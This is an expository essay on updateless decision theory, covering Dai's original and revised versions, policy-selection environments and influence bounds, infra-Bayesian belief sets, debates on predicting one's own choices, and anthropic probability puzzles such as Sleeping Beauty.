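### Dai's updateless theory

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* contains an early version of this model. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates it to 13 August 2009 and notes that Dai did not yet use the name "updateless". Dai treats the physical world as a program that runs the agent's program S as a subroutine. A history is then an execution history, which records what happens as the world program runs.

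The agent doesn't know which program its world corresponds to, so it has a list of candidates P₁, P₂, P₃, … and a utility for every combination of their execution histories. When it receives an input X, it estimates, for each possible output Y, how probable each combination would be if S returned Y on X. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility. If what it wants in one candidate world doesn't depend on what happens in the others, its preferences reduce to a probability for each program and a utility for each program's history. Dai did not require this, so his theory can represent agents who violate Independence between possible worlds.

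The agent never revises its probabilities. If a candidate program never runs S on X and doesn't depend in any other way on what S returns for X, it adds the same amount to the score of every output, so the agent can ignore it. A Bayesian would instead set the probabilities of such programs to zero and rescale the rest.

Dai used an urn example to show that such an agent can still reproduce Bayesian reasoning. The urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the program outputs a probability that the ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The program aims to maximize its average score over all 10! orders in which the balls could be drawn.

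Consider what it should answer after one red ball. Half of the orders begin with red, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is red too. An answer of q therefore contributes

1/2 × [4/9 × log q + 5/9 × log(1 − q)]

to the average score. This is highest when q is 4/9, the proportion of red balls left in the urn, which is also the answer that Bayes' rule gives. The factor of 1/2 is the probability of the observation, and it has no effect on the best q. The calculation works because the program's answers don't change the order of the balls, so its average score is a sum with one term for each observation.

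LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives dynamic consistency as a motive for the theory. A system that can foresee making choices it now disapproves of has an incentive to rewrite itself, which is risky. Dai's first version did not quite remove that incentive, because it chose one output at a time.

### From single outputs to whole strategies

In February 2010 Dai published a problem that his theory could not reliably solve. Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and otherwise they get nothing.

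Suppose that copy 1 is considering A. To score this output, it needs to know what copy 2 would do. If choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both outputs look worthless. If choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A, and both outputs look worth $10. Either way, copy 1 is indifferent and might settle on A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also settles on A, so they get nothing.

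Dai's solution was to set the input aside and compare complete mappings from inputs to outputs:

| On 1 | On 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two mappings tie for best. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way, for example by taking the third row. Each copy looks up its own number only after that, and one chooses A while the other chooses B. Tossing a coin would have been worth only $5 to each.

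McAllister describes the difference between the two versions using a function M, which represents the agent's beliefs about what depends on its output. In the original theory, M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the histories E occur if the program returns Y on input X. In the revised theory, M(f, E) is the probability that they occur if the program carries out the whole mapping f from inputs to outputs. The revised agent can find the best mapping before it receives any input, and then only has to remember that mapping. An agent using the original M must guess what it would do on every other input.

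One commenter defended the original theory by pointing out that a suitable M would solve Dai's problem. The agent could believe that on 1, A leads to $10 and B to nothing, and that on 2, B leads to $10 and A to nothing. Another commenter called this cheating, which seems right, because whoever gives the agent those beliefs has already compared the four mappings and picked one.

Dai claimed only that his solution works for agents that share both their source code and their preferences. A reader asked what would happen if two different programs received a spade and a club instead of the numbers 1 and 2. Neither program could be sure that the other puts the suits in the same order, so they might break the tie differently. Choosing a whole strategy coordinates the responses of one program, but not those of two programs that each choose their own strategy.

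### Environments that respond to strategies

In 2024 a LessWrong contributor began a series of posts on UDT1.01, a variant intended for agents with limited computing power. The series defines a policy-selection environment as a function e(h, s) that takes the history so far and the agent's strategy and returns the probability of each possible next observation. Multiplying these probabilities along a history gives P(h | s), the probability of that history under the strategy.

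In most models of a learning agent, the next observation depends only on what has already happened, including the agent's own actions. In a policy-selection environment, the next observation can also depend on what the strategy prescribes in situations that never arise. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the probability of receiving the prize after heads equals the probability that the strategy pays after tails.

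This generality makes the environment very large. With a actions, k possible observations and histories of length n, the contributor estimates that it takes about

a^(kⁿ) × kⁿ⁺¹

numbers to specify one, because each strategy needs its own entry at each history. With two actions, two observations and length 3, that is 2⁸ × 2⁴ = 4,096. At length 4 it is already about 2.1 million. (The estimate is generous. At length 3 there are seven points at which the agent acts and 128 deterministic strategies, so 7 × 128 = 896 numbers are enough.)

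The contributor therefore considered locally affine environments, in which the probability of each observation is an affine function of the strategy, meaning linear apart from a constant. In such an environment, making an action slightly more likely at one point changes the probability of the next observation at another point by an amount that doesn't depend on the rest of the strategy. This is like separability, but for the probabilities of observations instead of the values of strategies. Specifying a locally affine environment takes only about a × k²ⁿ⁺¹ numbers, which is 256 at length 3 and 1,024 at length 4.

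Few problems are affine, but an agent with a default strategy can use an affine model to approximate any smooth environment near that strategy, as a tangent approximates a curve. The approximation may fail for strategies far from the default. In the version of Dorothea's problem with a drug, Theodora cooperates with probability √(0.8p + 0.1) when Dorothea cooperates with probability p. The tangent at p = 0 has a slope of about 1.26, so at p = 1 it gives a value of about 1.58 for Theodora's probability of cooperating, which is impossible. The contributor calls an environment strongly locally affine if the approximation gives probabilities between 0 and 1 for every strategy.

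### Influence and probability

In an affine environment, one number can express how much a choice at one point affects what happens at another. Let there be two actions and two observations, each numbered 0 and 1. The probability of observation 1 after a history b is then

c + Σ m(b, b′) s(b′),

where s(b′) is the probability that the strategy takes action 1 after history b′, and c is a constant. The coefficient m(b, b′) is positive if taking action 1 at b′ makes observation 1 more likely after b, and negative if it makes it less likely. Its size without the sign is the influence of b′ on b. An influence of 0.03 means that switching actions at b′ shifts the probability of what follows b by three percentage points. In counterfactual mugging, the choice after tails has an influence of 1 on what follows heads.

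An agent can use these numbers to estimate which part of the tree should govern a choice. Suppose a choice at b′ also affects the first observation, and the possible gains and losses are similar in both places. If the probability of reaching b′ is greater than the influence of b′ on the start, the agent should mainly try to make things go well at b′. Otherwise, it should mainly consider how its choice affects the start.

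For example, suppose an agent watches ten tosses of a fair coin before it acts. Each sequence has a probability of 1/1,024, or about 0.001. If the agent's action after one particular sequence has an influence of 0.03 on the start, that is about 31 times the probability of the sequence, so the agent should choose based on the effect at the start unless the stakes after the tosses are more than 31 times as high. If the actions after all 1,024 sequences instead share a total influence of 0.5 equally, the influence of each action is only half the probability of its sequence, and the agent should choose based on the effect in the present branch.

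The comparison is only a rule of thumb because stakes often differ. In counterfactual mugging, cutting the prize from $10,000 to $50 would not change the influence, but the agent should then refuse to pay $100.

The contributor introduced influence mainly because of a worry that an updateless agent might be permanently bound by what it believed when it knew almost nothing. For example, its prior might give some weight to a world that rewards one particular strategy and severely punishes any departure from it. No observation could persuade the agent that it is safe to depart, because it would still think that doing so might make things go badly in a branch it can't see. In such a world, every choice has a large influence on the start.

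This can't happen in a strongly locally affine environment, because the total influence on any one point can't exceed 1. The proof compares two strategies. One takes action 1 wherever m is positive and action 0 wherever it is negative, and the other does the reverse. The probabilities of observation 1 under the two strategies differ by exactly the total influence, and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

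This also limits how often an agent should expect to defer to the start. Along any history, the number of points where influence exceeds probability is at most the sum of the ratios of influence to probability. Averaging over histories weights each ratio by the probability of reaching its point, which cancels the probability in the ratio and leaves the total influence. The agent therefore expects to defer to the start at most once. It might still defer constantly in a history that it thought very improbable, and a bad prior does the most harm there. Choices can also influence every later point, and the contributor admitted that adding up these effects is messy.

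The bound is reassuring only if the agent's world is affine or nearly affine. It does not help an agent whose prior includes the punishing world, because someone would first have to justify excluding that world.

### The Surprise Game

The contributor's Surprise Game shows that an agent may be unable to choose its actions separately even when probabilities are affine. The agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. Fighting gives a reward of 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The probability that the monster is prepared equals the probability p that the agent chooses to fight.

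Each probability in the game depends linearly on p. But the agent wins only if it fights and the monster is unprepared, which has probability p(1 − p). The value of the strategy is therefore

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

Utility is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16 (0.5625), compared with 0.5 for never fighting and 0 for always fighting. The step from probabilities to utility loses the affine form because P(h | s) is a product and both of its factors depend on the strategy here.

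The slope of the value is 0.5 − 2p, so an agent that expects to fight with a probability below 1/4 gains by fighting slightly more often, and one that expects a probability above 1/4 gains by fighting slightly less often. The contributor proposed that an agent with limited computing power could improve its strategy in such small steps. The agent would sometimes stop at a strategy that is better than similar strategies but not the best overall, a weakness that ratifiable strategies also have in the absent-minded driver's problem. The contributor hoped that this would matter less when strategies can vary in very many ways.

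In a second proposal, the agent works out which action it would be slightly better to take more often, and takes that action. If it expects to fight with a probability below 1/4, it fights, and if it expects a higher probability, it plays safe. Any confident prediction it makes of its own choice will therefore be wrong. The contributor expected that if the agent reasoned well enough, its forecasts of its probability of fighting would settle close to 1/4. It would then behave as if it were randomising, without using a random device.

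That may work against a monster that knows no more than the agent does. If the monster can calculate the agent's decision in advance, it will be prepared exactly when the agent fights. Fighting then always yields 0, and the agent should play safe every time.

### Sets of distributions

The models so far give each strategy one distribution over histories. In Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian theory, a belief function assigns each strategy a set of distributions instead. In simplified form, the agent scores each strategy by its lowest expected utility across the distributions in its set, and chooses the strategy with the highest score. If every set contains a single distribution, the score is V(s).

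In counterfactual mugging, this lets an agent be unsure of the prior probability of heads. Suppose she allows any value between 0.01 and 0.5. Paying does worst at 0.01, where its expected value is 0.01 × $10,000 − 0.99 × $100 = $1. Refusing is worth $0, so she pays. If her range extended down to 0.001, paying would lose money on average in the worst case, and she would refuse. She doesn't have to name an exact prior, but her choice depends on the lower limit of her range.

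Agents of this kind can violate Independence. If the probability of heads might be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet that pays 1 on heads scores 0.4, and so does a bet that pays 1 on tails. An even mixture of the two bets wins with probability 1/2 whatever the coin's bias, so it scores 0.5, more than either bet alone. In 2009 Nesov thought he might find preferences that no single prior and utility function could represent, and these are an example.

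An agent can still update, but if it wants to keep to its plan, it has to know what its strategy does in the branches that did not occur, because the worst distribution depends on the payoffs in all the branches together. For someone who has bet only on heads, the worst distribution is a coin biased towards tails, but for someone who has bet equally on both, the bias does not affect the payoff.

### Where the distributions come from

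The formula for V(s) doesn't determine how a history depends on a strategy. In the Smoking Lesion problem, smoking is pleasant and harmless, but a lesion causes cancer and also makes people likely to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often than other people. Someone who took P(h | s) from those frequencies would conclude that it is better not to smoke.

AlephNeil argued that an updateless agent should smoke. The lesion can affect what people do, but an agent choosing a strategy is deciding afresh what her program will be, and that choice doesn't change whether she has the lesion. The lesion should therefore have the same probability under both strategies. Newcomb's predictor is different because she bases her prediction on the strategy itself. One reader liked the account in general but said that this treatment of the lesion "seems like cheating". The complaint has some force. Someone still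 has to decide which correlations belong in P(h | s), so the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory remains.

Another difficulty arises when the strategy is a fixed program S. Mathematics determines what S returns on X, so if it returns Y, the statement "S returns Z on X" is false. The agent still has to estimate what would happen if that statement were true. Dai assigned this task to what he called a mathematical intuition subroutine and left its workings as an open problem. In 2023, he still listed this problem among the questions about updateless theories that he considered unsolved.

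The prior over worlds is just as hard to specify. Dai suggested having preferences about all mathematical structures by default, because we can't exclude the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically. In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai considered a rule that would specify whose prior to use. Given an input, the program would return the output its creator would have listed for it in a giant table of the best output for every possible input. This rule uses the creator's standpoint at the moment of programming, and it implies paying in counterfactual mugging. But the creator needs a prior too, as a commenter implied by naming the idea "pass the buck" decision theory.

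Dai also pointed out that updateless theory turns questions about self-locating belief into ethical questions about how much to care for each copy. He wasn't sure this was wrong, but he doubted it counted as a solution until someone showed either which preferences are right or that there is no right answer.

### Dai's later doubts

By 2023 Dai was no longer sure that updateless decision theory was on the right track. One of his doubts concerned people's indexical values, which refer to "me". A utility function over histories can't express these values, because it ranks only what happens in the whole world.

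Suppose someone is about to be copied, and one copy will wake in a red room and the other in a green room. Beforehand, she would want the red-room copy to give up $100 if the other copy then received $150. But if the red-room copy cares only about herself when she wakes, she would rather keep the $100. Anyone who could foresee this and modify herself would remove the selfish preference, yet people do seem to have such preferences. Dai noted that an updateless agent may value the red-room copy more than the green-room copy, if she does so from the start and doesn't change her mind when she sees the colour of her room.

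Kosoy compared this conflict to the impatience that leads people to abandon their long-term plans. She thought rational copies should be able to resolve it by negotiating. That is a reasonable goal for someone who has not yet been copied, but it gives the selfish copy in the red room little reason to hand over money she already has.

Another doubt was about agents who meet others unlike themselves. Suppose nine tenths of a population are updateless, the rest follow causal decision theory, and nobody can tell which kind another agent is. They are paired at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays 0, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. The updateless agents cooperate, since each expects the others like her to make the same choice, and they average 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7. The causal agents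 defect and average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so a causal agent in that population would not want to become updateless. One commenter replied that any small group playing for itself would gain in the same way. Dai answered that a minority of updateless agents among causal ones would gain nothing, so the decision theories must matter as well as the size of each group.

Another problem on Dai's 2023 list is that the theory assumes an agent can read its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols. Such an agent can treat "would that other program return the same output as mine?" as a mathematical question, even if it is a hard one. People have no access to their own code. A reader objected that people reason about such connections anyway, as when someone votes because democracy would fail if everybody like her stayed at home. But a voter can only guess how many other people's decisions are correlated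 with hers, and P(h | s) is no more accurate than her guess. She may also be unsure what she would do in circumstances she has never faced, and then she doesn't know which strategy s is hers.

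## Probability distributions over the strategies themselves

A voter who doesn't know which strategy is hers could still assign a probability to each strategy it might be. Perhaps Nesov meant something like this when he wondered about "lifting" the probabilities of observations to strategies, but he did not develop the idea. A distribution over strategies could describe deliberate randomisation, a belief about what the agent will do, or the agent's preferences. Game theorists have studied randomisation, and philosophers have argued about whether people can predict their own choices. They were not answering Nesov, so applying their results to his question requires interpretation.

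All three proposals face the same obstacle. Suppose again that an agent will observe o₁ or o₂ and can do A, B or C, and that the nine strategies have these probabilities:

| | A on o₂ | B on o₂ | C on o₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on o₁ | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B on o₁ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| C on o₁ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The 0.40 is the probability that the agent's strategy prescribes A for o₁, not the probability that she observes o₁ and does A. The row totals add up to 1, as do the column totals, because every strategy prescribes an action for each observation. In Nesov's six-element model, one process's options had a total weight of r and the other's had 1 − r. Here both totals are 1, so nothing corresponds to r, and the table would be the same however often o₁ occurred.

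### Choosing a strategy at random

Game theorists distinguish two ways to randomise. A player who uses a mixed strategy draws one complete deterministic strategy before the game and follows it throughout. A player who uses a behaviour strategy makes a separate random draw each time she has to act. The table describes a mixed strategy. The corresponding behaviour strategy uses only the totals, so on o₁ the player does A with probability 0.40, B with probability 0.35 and C with probability 0.25.

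The walker can use either of the two and it makes no difference. She sees only one forecast, so it doesn't matter how her response to it correlates with the response she would have made to the other. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that this holds for any player with perfect recall, meaning one who never forgets what she has observed or done. For every mixed strategy, such a player has a behaviour strategy that gives each outcome the same probability whatever the other players do, and vice versa.

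Each half of the theorem can fail when a player forgets. Suppose a player chooses left or right twice, and by her second choice she has forgotten her first. She can go left twice or right twice with equal probability by tossing one coin before she starts. No behaviour strategy produces this result. If she tosses a coin at each choice, for example, her choices match only half the time.

The program that earns 1 when its responses to o₁ and o₂ differ is in a similar position. Suppose the reader predicts its random draws by running it on both inputs, so the program acts twice, with no memory of one run during the other. Its responses differ with probability 0.45 if it draws a whole strategy from the table, and with probability 0.66 if it makes separate draws using the totals.

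The absent-minded driver illustrates the opposite failure. A mixture of always exiting and always continuing is worth at most 1, while his best plan, a behaviour strategy that randomises at each junction, is worth 4/3. To get home he must continue once and then exit. Neither deterministic strategy does this, so no mixture of them ever gets him home, whereas his best plan does so with probability 2/9. A distribution over his deterministic strategies therefore cannot describe his best plan. To include it, we have to count each probability of continuing as a separate strategy.

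The agent chooses a randomisation, just as she chooses a strategy. The 0.40 in the table would describe how she has set her random device, which is unrelated to how likely rain is.

### Predicting one's own choice

A distribution could instead express the agent's uncertainty about which strategy she will adopt. Several philosophers deny that she can have such a belief while she is deciding. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* discusses an argument that Wolfgang Spohn gave in 1977. On this argument, a decision maker picks the act she likes most, based on what each act would lead to and how much she would like the result. The probability that she will perform an act plays no part in this, and nobody could infer it from her choices or preferences.

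Spohn added that bets cannot reveal a person's probability for her own choice either. Suppose a diner values red wine at 10 and white at 8. One bet costs 1 and pays 4 if she orders white, and another costs 97 and pays 100 if she does. If these were bets on the weather, she would accept the first only at a probability of at least 0.25 and the second only at 0.97 or more. But here her decision depends on the gain, not the odds, and she gains 3 from either bet by ordering white. She would therefore accept whichever bet she was offered, order white and end up with 11 instead of 10.

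Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that this has to happen if we define degrees of belief by choices among gambles, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey did, because a bet on one's present act becomes part of that act's payoff. Ramsey did allow people to have probabilities for their future acts, as when someone wonders whether he will be able to keep doing something.

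Isaac Levi based a further argument on such bets. Suppose an agent strictly prefers a to b and can buy a bet that pays S if she chooses a. Since she can buy the bet and then choose a, she should be willing to pay any price up to S. If that price measures her belief, she is certain that she will choose a. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, holds that an option must be a serious possibility for the person who is choosing. Her certainty therefore means that b is no longer an option, and her principles of choice have nothing left to rule out. Levi claims that probabilities for one's own choices make principles of choice empty if they guide bets in the usual way, and are useless in deliberation if they don't. He does not claim that predicting one's own choice is contradictory.

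Rabinowicz critically examines these arguments in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* Liu and Price quote him as replying that a bet no longer measures an event's probability when the offer of the bet changes that probability. Hájek gives the example that he is highly confident he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if he had a million dollars riding on it. Hájek also points out that a rational person may doubt that she will choose rationally, and that even if she has no such doubt, she may still have to work out which option is rational.

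Levi replied to Rabinowicz that buying the bet and choosing *a* are, by hypothesis, a single option, so the buyer has no doubt that she will choose *a*. This reply defends the price of *S* but does not show that the price measures her belief, and Levi says that his argument assumes it does.

James Joyce thought that beliefs about one's own decision are self-fulfilling. As the diner comes to see red wine as the better choice, she becomes more confident that she will order it, and her confidence is evidence that she will. Joyce agreed that "I will probably order red, so I should" is bad reasoning, and he did not use an act's probability to calculate its expected utility. Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Ramsey disagree mainly about whether to call an intention a belief. This seems right, since both thought that someone deciding does not have to infer what she will do from her past behaviour.

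Hájek also points out that a ban on such probabilities would rule out others. If the diner is sure that her twin will order whatever she orders, she cannot have a probability for his order without having one for her own. If she knows that she is one of two agents but not which, she can be sure of obeying the ban only by having no probabilities for what either of them will do. A program that knows it has copies faces both problems, so under the ban it would have to do without forecasts of much of what happens around it. This is a strong reason to reject the ban.

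Spohn's claim that probabilities for strategies play no role in choosing is harder to dismiss. The formula V(s) = Σ P(h | s)U(h) ranks strategies without using a probability P(s) for any of them. Levi similarly says that an agent needs probabilities for the consequences of each option, given that option, but not for the option itself.

Hájek's best counterexample is a theory of deliberation by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. The agent starts undecided, with a probability for each option. She uses these probabilities to calculate expected utilities, raises the probability of options that do better than her present mixture, and repeats this until she settles on one. An agent in the Surprise Game also needs a probability for its own act, because it has to estimate how likely it is to fight before it can tell whether fighting slightly more often would help. So Spohn's claim applies to an agent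 that can compare whole strategies, but not to one that improves its strategy in small steps.

In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn later conceded that an agent can have probabilities for her later acts if she knows which situations she might reach and what would be best in each. For the act she must choose now, he allowed only the trivial result that the best option gets probability 1 after she has identified it. An agent who chooses her whole strategy at once would therefore have no informative distribution over strategies at any time. Other people could still assign nontrivial probabilities to her strategies. For example, a programmer who has written four versions of a program and forgotten which one she installed can give each a probability of 1/4.

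### Conditioning on a strategy

If an agent is certain that she won't follow a strategy s, then P(s) is zero, and the usual textbook definition of P(o | s) as P(o and s)/P(s) is undefined. She then can't calculate what would happen if she followed s, although she may need that calculation to justify rejecting it. Ramsey and Hájek avoid this problem by treating conditional probability as basic, so that someone can have a degree of belief in q given p without having one in p. Specifying P(h | s) directly for each strategy also avoids it.

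In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) keep the textbook definition, so they require the agent's model of the world, which includes the agent itself, to give every action a positive probability. They acknowledge that this conflicts with their assumption that the agent's strategy is deterministic. Conditioning on a long strategy is still a problem. If the model gives each of two actions a probability of 1/2 at every step, the probability of following a particular strategy for ten steps is 1/1,024, and the probability of following it forever is zero. They avoid the zero probability by giving the agent a finite lifetime.

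Everitt and colleagues ask whether an evidential agent that acts many times should condition on its next action alone or on its entire future strategy. A causal agent gets the same results either way because it treats its actions as interventions, which give it no evidence about hidden facts. In their example, a parasite makes its hosts likely to pet kittens, and a doctor can detect and remove it for a fee. An agent that conditions on its entire strategy takes the fact that it would not pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it doesn't see the doctor. An agent that conditions only on its next action ignores this evidence until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor. Skipping the doctor looks like a mistake, because deciding not to pet kittens does not make anyone healthier.

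Everitt and colleagues take conditioning on a strategy to mean conditioning on the agent's actual actions agreeing with it. This gives the agent less information than the complete list of its instructions would, because a history in which it observes o₁ and does A agrees with all three strategies that prescribe A on o₁. The probabilities of agreement for the nine strategies therefore add up to 3 instead of 1.

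Conditioning on agreement can also distort forecasts. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and in either case the agent does something ordinary with probability 0.99 and something bizarre with probability 0.01. Consider a plan to do the bizarre thing if it rains and the ordinary thing if it doesn't. Rain followed by the bizarre act has probability 0.005, and dry weather followed by the ordinary act has probability 0.495. Given that the agent's actions agree with the plan, the probability of rain is 0.005/0.5, or 1%.

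Everitt and colleagues consider whether an agent could use such plans to make rain unlikely. They reply that their theory would rule out most of these plans, because the bizarre act would usually not be the best one if it did rain. This prevents the agent from adopting the plan, but 1% is still a bad forecast of rain for someone who has just learned what the plan is. A distribution over complete lists of instructions, like the table of nine strategies, avoids this error because rain can be independent of which list the agent has.

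An agent that conditions on its entire future strategy is still not updateless, because it first updates on what it has already seen. Everitt and colleagues discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the closed box before choosing. Both kinds of evidential agent refuse to look, because they know they would take both boxes after seeing its contents.

### A prior that represents preferences

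Nesov was thinking about how to represent preferences, so P(s) and V(s) might together represent what the agent prefers. P(s) would then be neither a randomisation nor a forecast. If the agent compares only single strategies, she ranks them by V(s), and any P is compatible with that ranking.

P begins to matter when she compares sets of strategies, such as "do A on o₁", which leaves her response to o₂ open. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the value of such a set is the average of its members' values, weighted by P(s).

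For the program that earns 1 when its responses differ, this rule gives each action on o₁ a definite value, which it lacked before, but the value depends on an assumption about what the program would do on o₂. With the probabilities in the table of nine strategies, doing A on o₁ is worth (0.10 + 0.10)/0.40 = 0.50, doing B is worth 0.15/0.35 = 0.43, and doing C is worth 0.10/0.25 = 0.40. If all nine strategies are equally probable, each action is worth 2/3. If the program is almost certain to do A on o₂, doing A on o₁ is worth almost nothing, and doing B or C is worth almost 1.

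Such a prior can even lead the walker to the wrong choice, although her values are separable. On "rain", the umbrella is better than the coat by 1.0 whatever she does on "dry". Suppose the prior gives almost all its probability to two strategies: taking the umbrella on both forecasts, which is worth 5.0, and wearing the coat on "rain" but taking neither on "dry", which is worth 5.5. By the averaging rule, "take the umbrella on 'rain'" is worth about 5.0 and "wear the coat on 'rain'" about 5.5. The coat gets the higher value because the prior pairs it with a better response to "dry". This can't happen if the prior treats her two responses as independent.

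Her preferences among enough sets of strategies might determine P, apart from the freedom that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework leaves. But they would determine only the weight of each list of instructions, and wouldn't establish that the forecast "rain" has probability 0.58.

### From strategies back to observations

To calculate the probability of an observation, we also need a model that gives its probability under each strategy. Then

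P(o) = Σ P(s)P(o | s),

where the sum runs over all strategies. This is the ordinary law of total probability. Spohn comes close to it in *Strategic Rationality*, where he represents an agent's opinions by a separate distribution for each course of action. He notes that a probability for each course of action is exactly what it would take to combine them into a single distribution, but he objects to adding one. He doesn't discuss Nesov's question, and the applications of the formula that follow are not his.

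For the walker, P("rain" | s) is 0.58 under every strategy, so the sum is 0.58 whatever the values of P(s). She can therefore assign a probability to the forecast even if Levi is right that she should assign none to her own strategy. Spohn requires that the probability of an event never depend on later actions, so in his models every observation that precedes the agent's first act also has the same probability under every strategy.

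Transparent boxes violate Spohn's requirement, because whether the second box is full depends on what the agent would do on seeing it full. Let q be the total probability of the strategies that take only the full box. A perfect predictor puts the $1 million there for exactly those strategies, so the probability of a full box is q, which is also the probability that the agent is a one-boxer in this sense. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, the probability of a full box is

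0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

An experimenter who knows that 70% of subjects are one-boxers should expect 66% of the boxes to be full. If she sees that a subject's box is full, she should raise her probability that he is a one-boxer from 0.70 to 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95.

The subject would go wrong if he used the same 66% to choose. If he keeps it fixed while comparing his options, taking one box is worth $660,000 and taking both is worth $661,000, so he takes both. But judged in advance, always taking one box is worth far more than always taking both. The 66% is an average over strategies, so it doesn't show how much the probability of a full box depends on which strategy he has. The probability that the formula gives to observations is useful for forecasting, but not for choosing in this problem.

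### When an observation occurs more than once

With copies, an observation can occur several times in one history. P(o | s) could then be the probability that it occurs at least once, or we could replace it with the expected number of times it occurs. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a program runs in one room, after heads, or in two, after tails. Each run independently sees a red or a green screen with equal probability. The program's strategy doesn't affect any of this, so P(s) drops out of the calculation, and the results are:

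| | After heads | After tails | Overall | Credence in tails on seeing red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least one red screen | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/8 | 3/5 |
| Expected number of red screens | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |

Halfing gives a credence of 3/5, and thirding gives 2/3. Someone who bets on whether a red screen will appear needs the 5/8, while someone who must pay a fee for each red screen needs the 3/4. An expected number is not a probability and can be greater than 1. Sleeping Beauty's expected number of wakings, for example, can be 1.5.

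The choice between the two also affects what an agent can infer about its own strategy. Suppose the absent-minded driver has forgotten his plan and thinks it equally likely that he always continues or always exits. When he reaches a junction, he can reason that he would have reached at least one under either plan, so the probability that he always continues is still 1/2. He can also reason that he reaches two junctions if he always continues and only one if he always exits, which raises this probability to 2/3. Knowing how likely each plan was and what happens under each doesn't tell him which number to use.

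## Observation probabilities apart from choice

A passenger who can't control where the car goes can still wonder which junction it has reached. In a discussion of selfish preferences in updateless decision theory, a LessWrong contributor argued that probabilities encode what someone should expect to see on looking outside, and that they rest on a theorem that doesn't mention decisions, published by the physicist Richard Cox in 1946. On this view, the absent-minded driver's credences are still accurate, since they match how often he is at each junction, but they no longer have their usual connection with what he should do.

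Another contributor made a similar point with a penny. If someone spends a day betting as though the penny lands heads 99 times in 100, about half the tosses will still land heads. The weights she uses in her decisions don't determine what she will observe. The reply was that anyone with a reasonable prior would learn from the tosses and change her bets. Both sides seem right about pennies, but when an agent can be copied, "what will I observe?" may not refer to a single series of observations.

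### What Cox's theorem covers

Cox assumed that a single real number can express how plausible a proposition is given some information. He also assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A. If different ways of calculating the same plausibility must agree, then under some technical conditions plausibilities can be rescaled to follow the rules of probability.

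Claims about location fit these assumptions at any single moment. During one of Sleeping Beauty's wakings, "today is Monday" is either true or false, and she can join it to other claims with "and", "or" and "not". Any numerical credence she has in it should follow the rules of probability. But halfing and thirding both follow them, so the theorem doesn't determine which she should use. The theorem also assumes a fixed body of information, whereas "today is Monday" becomes false overnight, so it doesn't settle how her credences on Sunday should constrain those she has on waking.

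Some claims about copies may be neither true nor false. The contributor who appealed to Cox imagined a mind running on wires so thick that someone could slice the machine lengthwise into two thinner ones, each running the same program. It is unclear whether the machine runs one mind or two before the cut. Suppose Beauty runs on one thick machine after heads and on two thin ones after tails. Thirding gives heads 1/3 if she counts machines and 1/2 if she counts the amount of wire. The contributor replied that an agent's idea of what counts as a person is part of how it sees the world, and that the agent can't change this idea at will. That prevents wishful thinking, but two agents with different ideas of what counts as a person would still expect different things from the same experiment.

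### A probability space for observers with copies

In *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers*, the mathematician Martin Barlow (2024) tried to state the dispute entirely within standard probability theory. He asked what set of possibilities Elga's argument for 1/3 refers to. His answer was pairs, each made up of a result of the toss and a day, because the two results alone each have probability 1/2 and don't include "today is Monday". An outsider who watches the whole experiment assigns probabilities only to results, while Beauty assigns them to pairs.

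Her probabilities obey the axioms that Andrei Kolmogorov gave in 1933. None is negative, they add up to 1, and the probability that one of two mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. But her probabilities can't be derived from the outsider's with these axioms alone. Barlow set out candidates for the missing connection in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2025), a revised version of the paper.

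Let a be the probability of heads and Monday, and b the probability of tails and Monday, which leaves 1 − a − b for tails and Tuesday. Three principles each supply one equation:

- Indifference makes the two days equally likely given tails, so a + 2b = 1.
- Equivalent information requires Beauty to agree about the coin with an outsider who telephones her on Monday, because each knows everything relevant that the other knows. Heads then has probability 1/2 given that it is Monday, so a = b.
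- The Principal Principle, which comes from David Lewis, requires her credence in heads to match the coin's known chance, so a = 1/2.

Any two of these equations determine her credences, but no solution satisfies all three:

| Principles kept | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference and equivalent information (thirding) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Indifference and the Principal Principle (halfing) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
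| Equivalent information and the Principal Principle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

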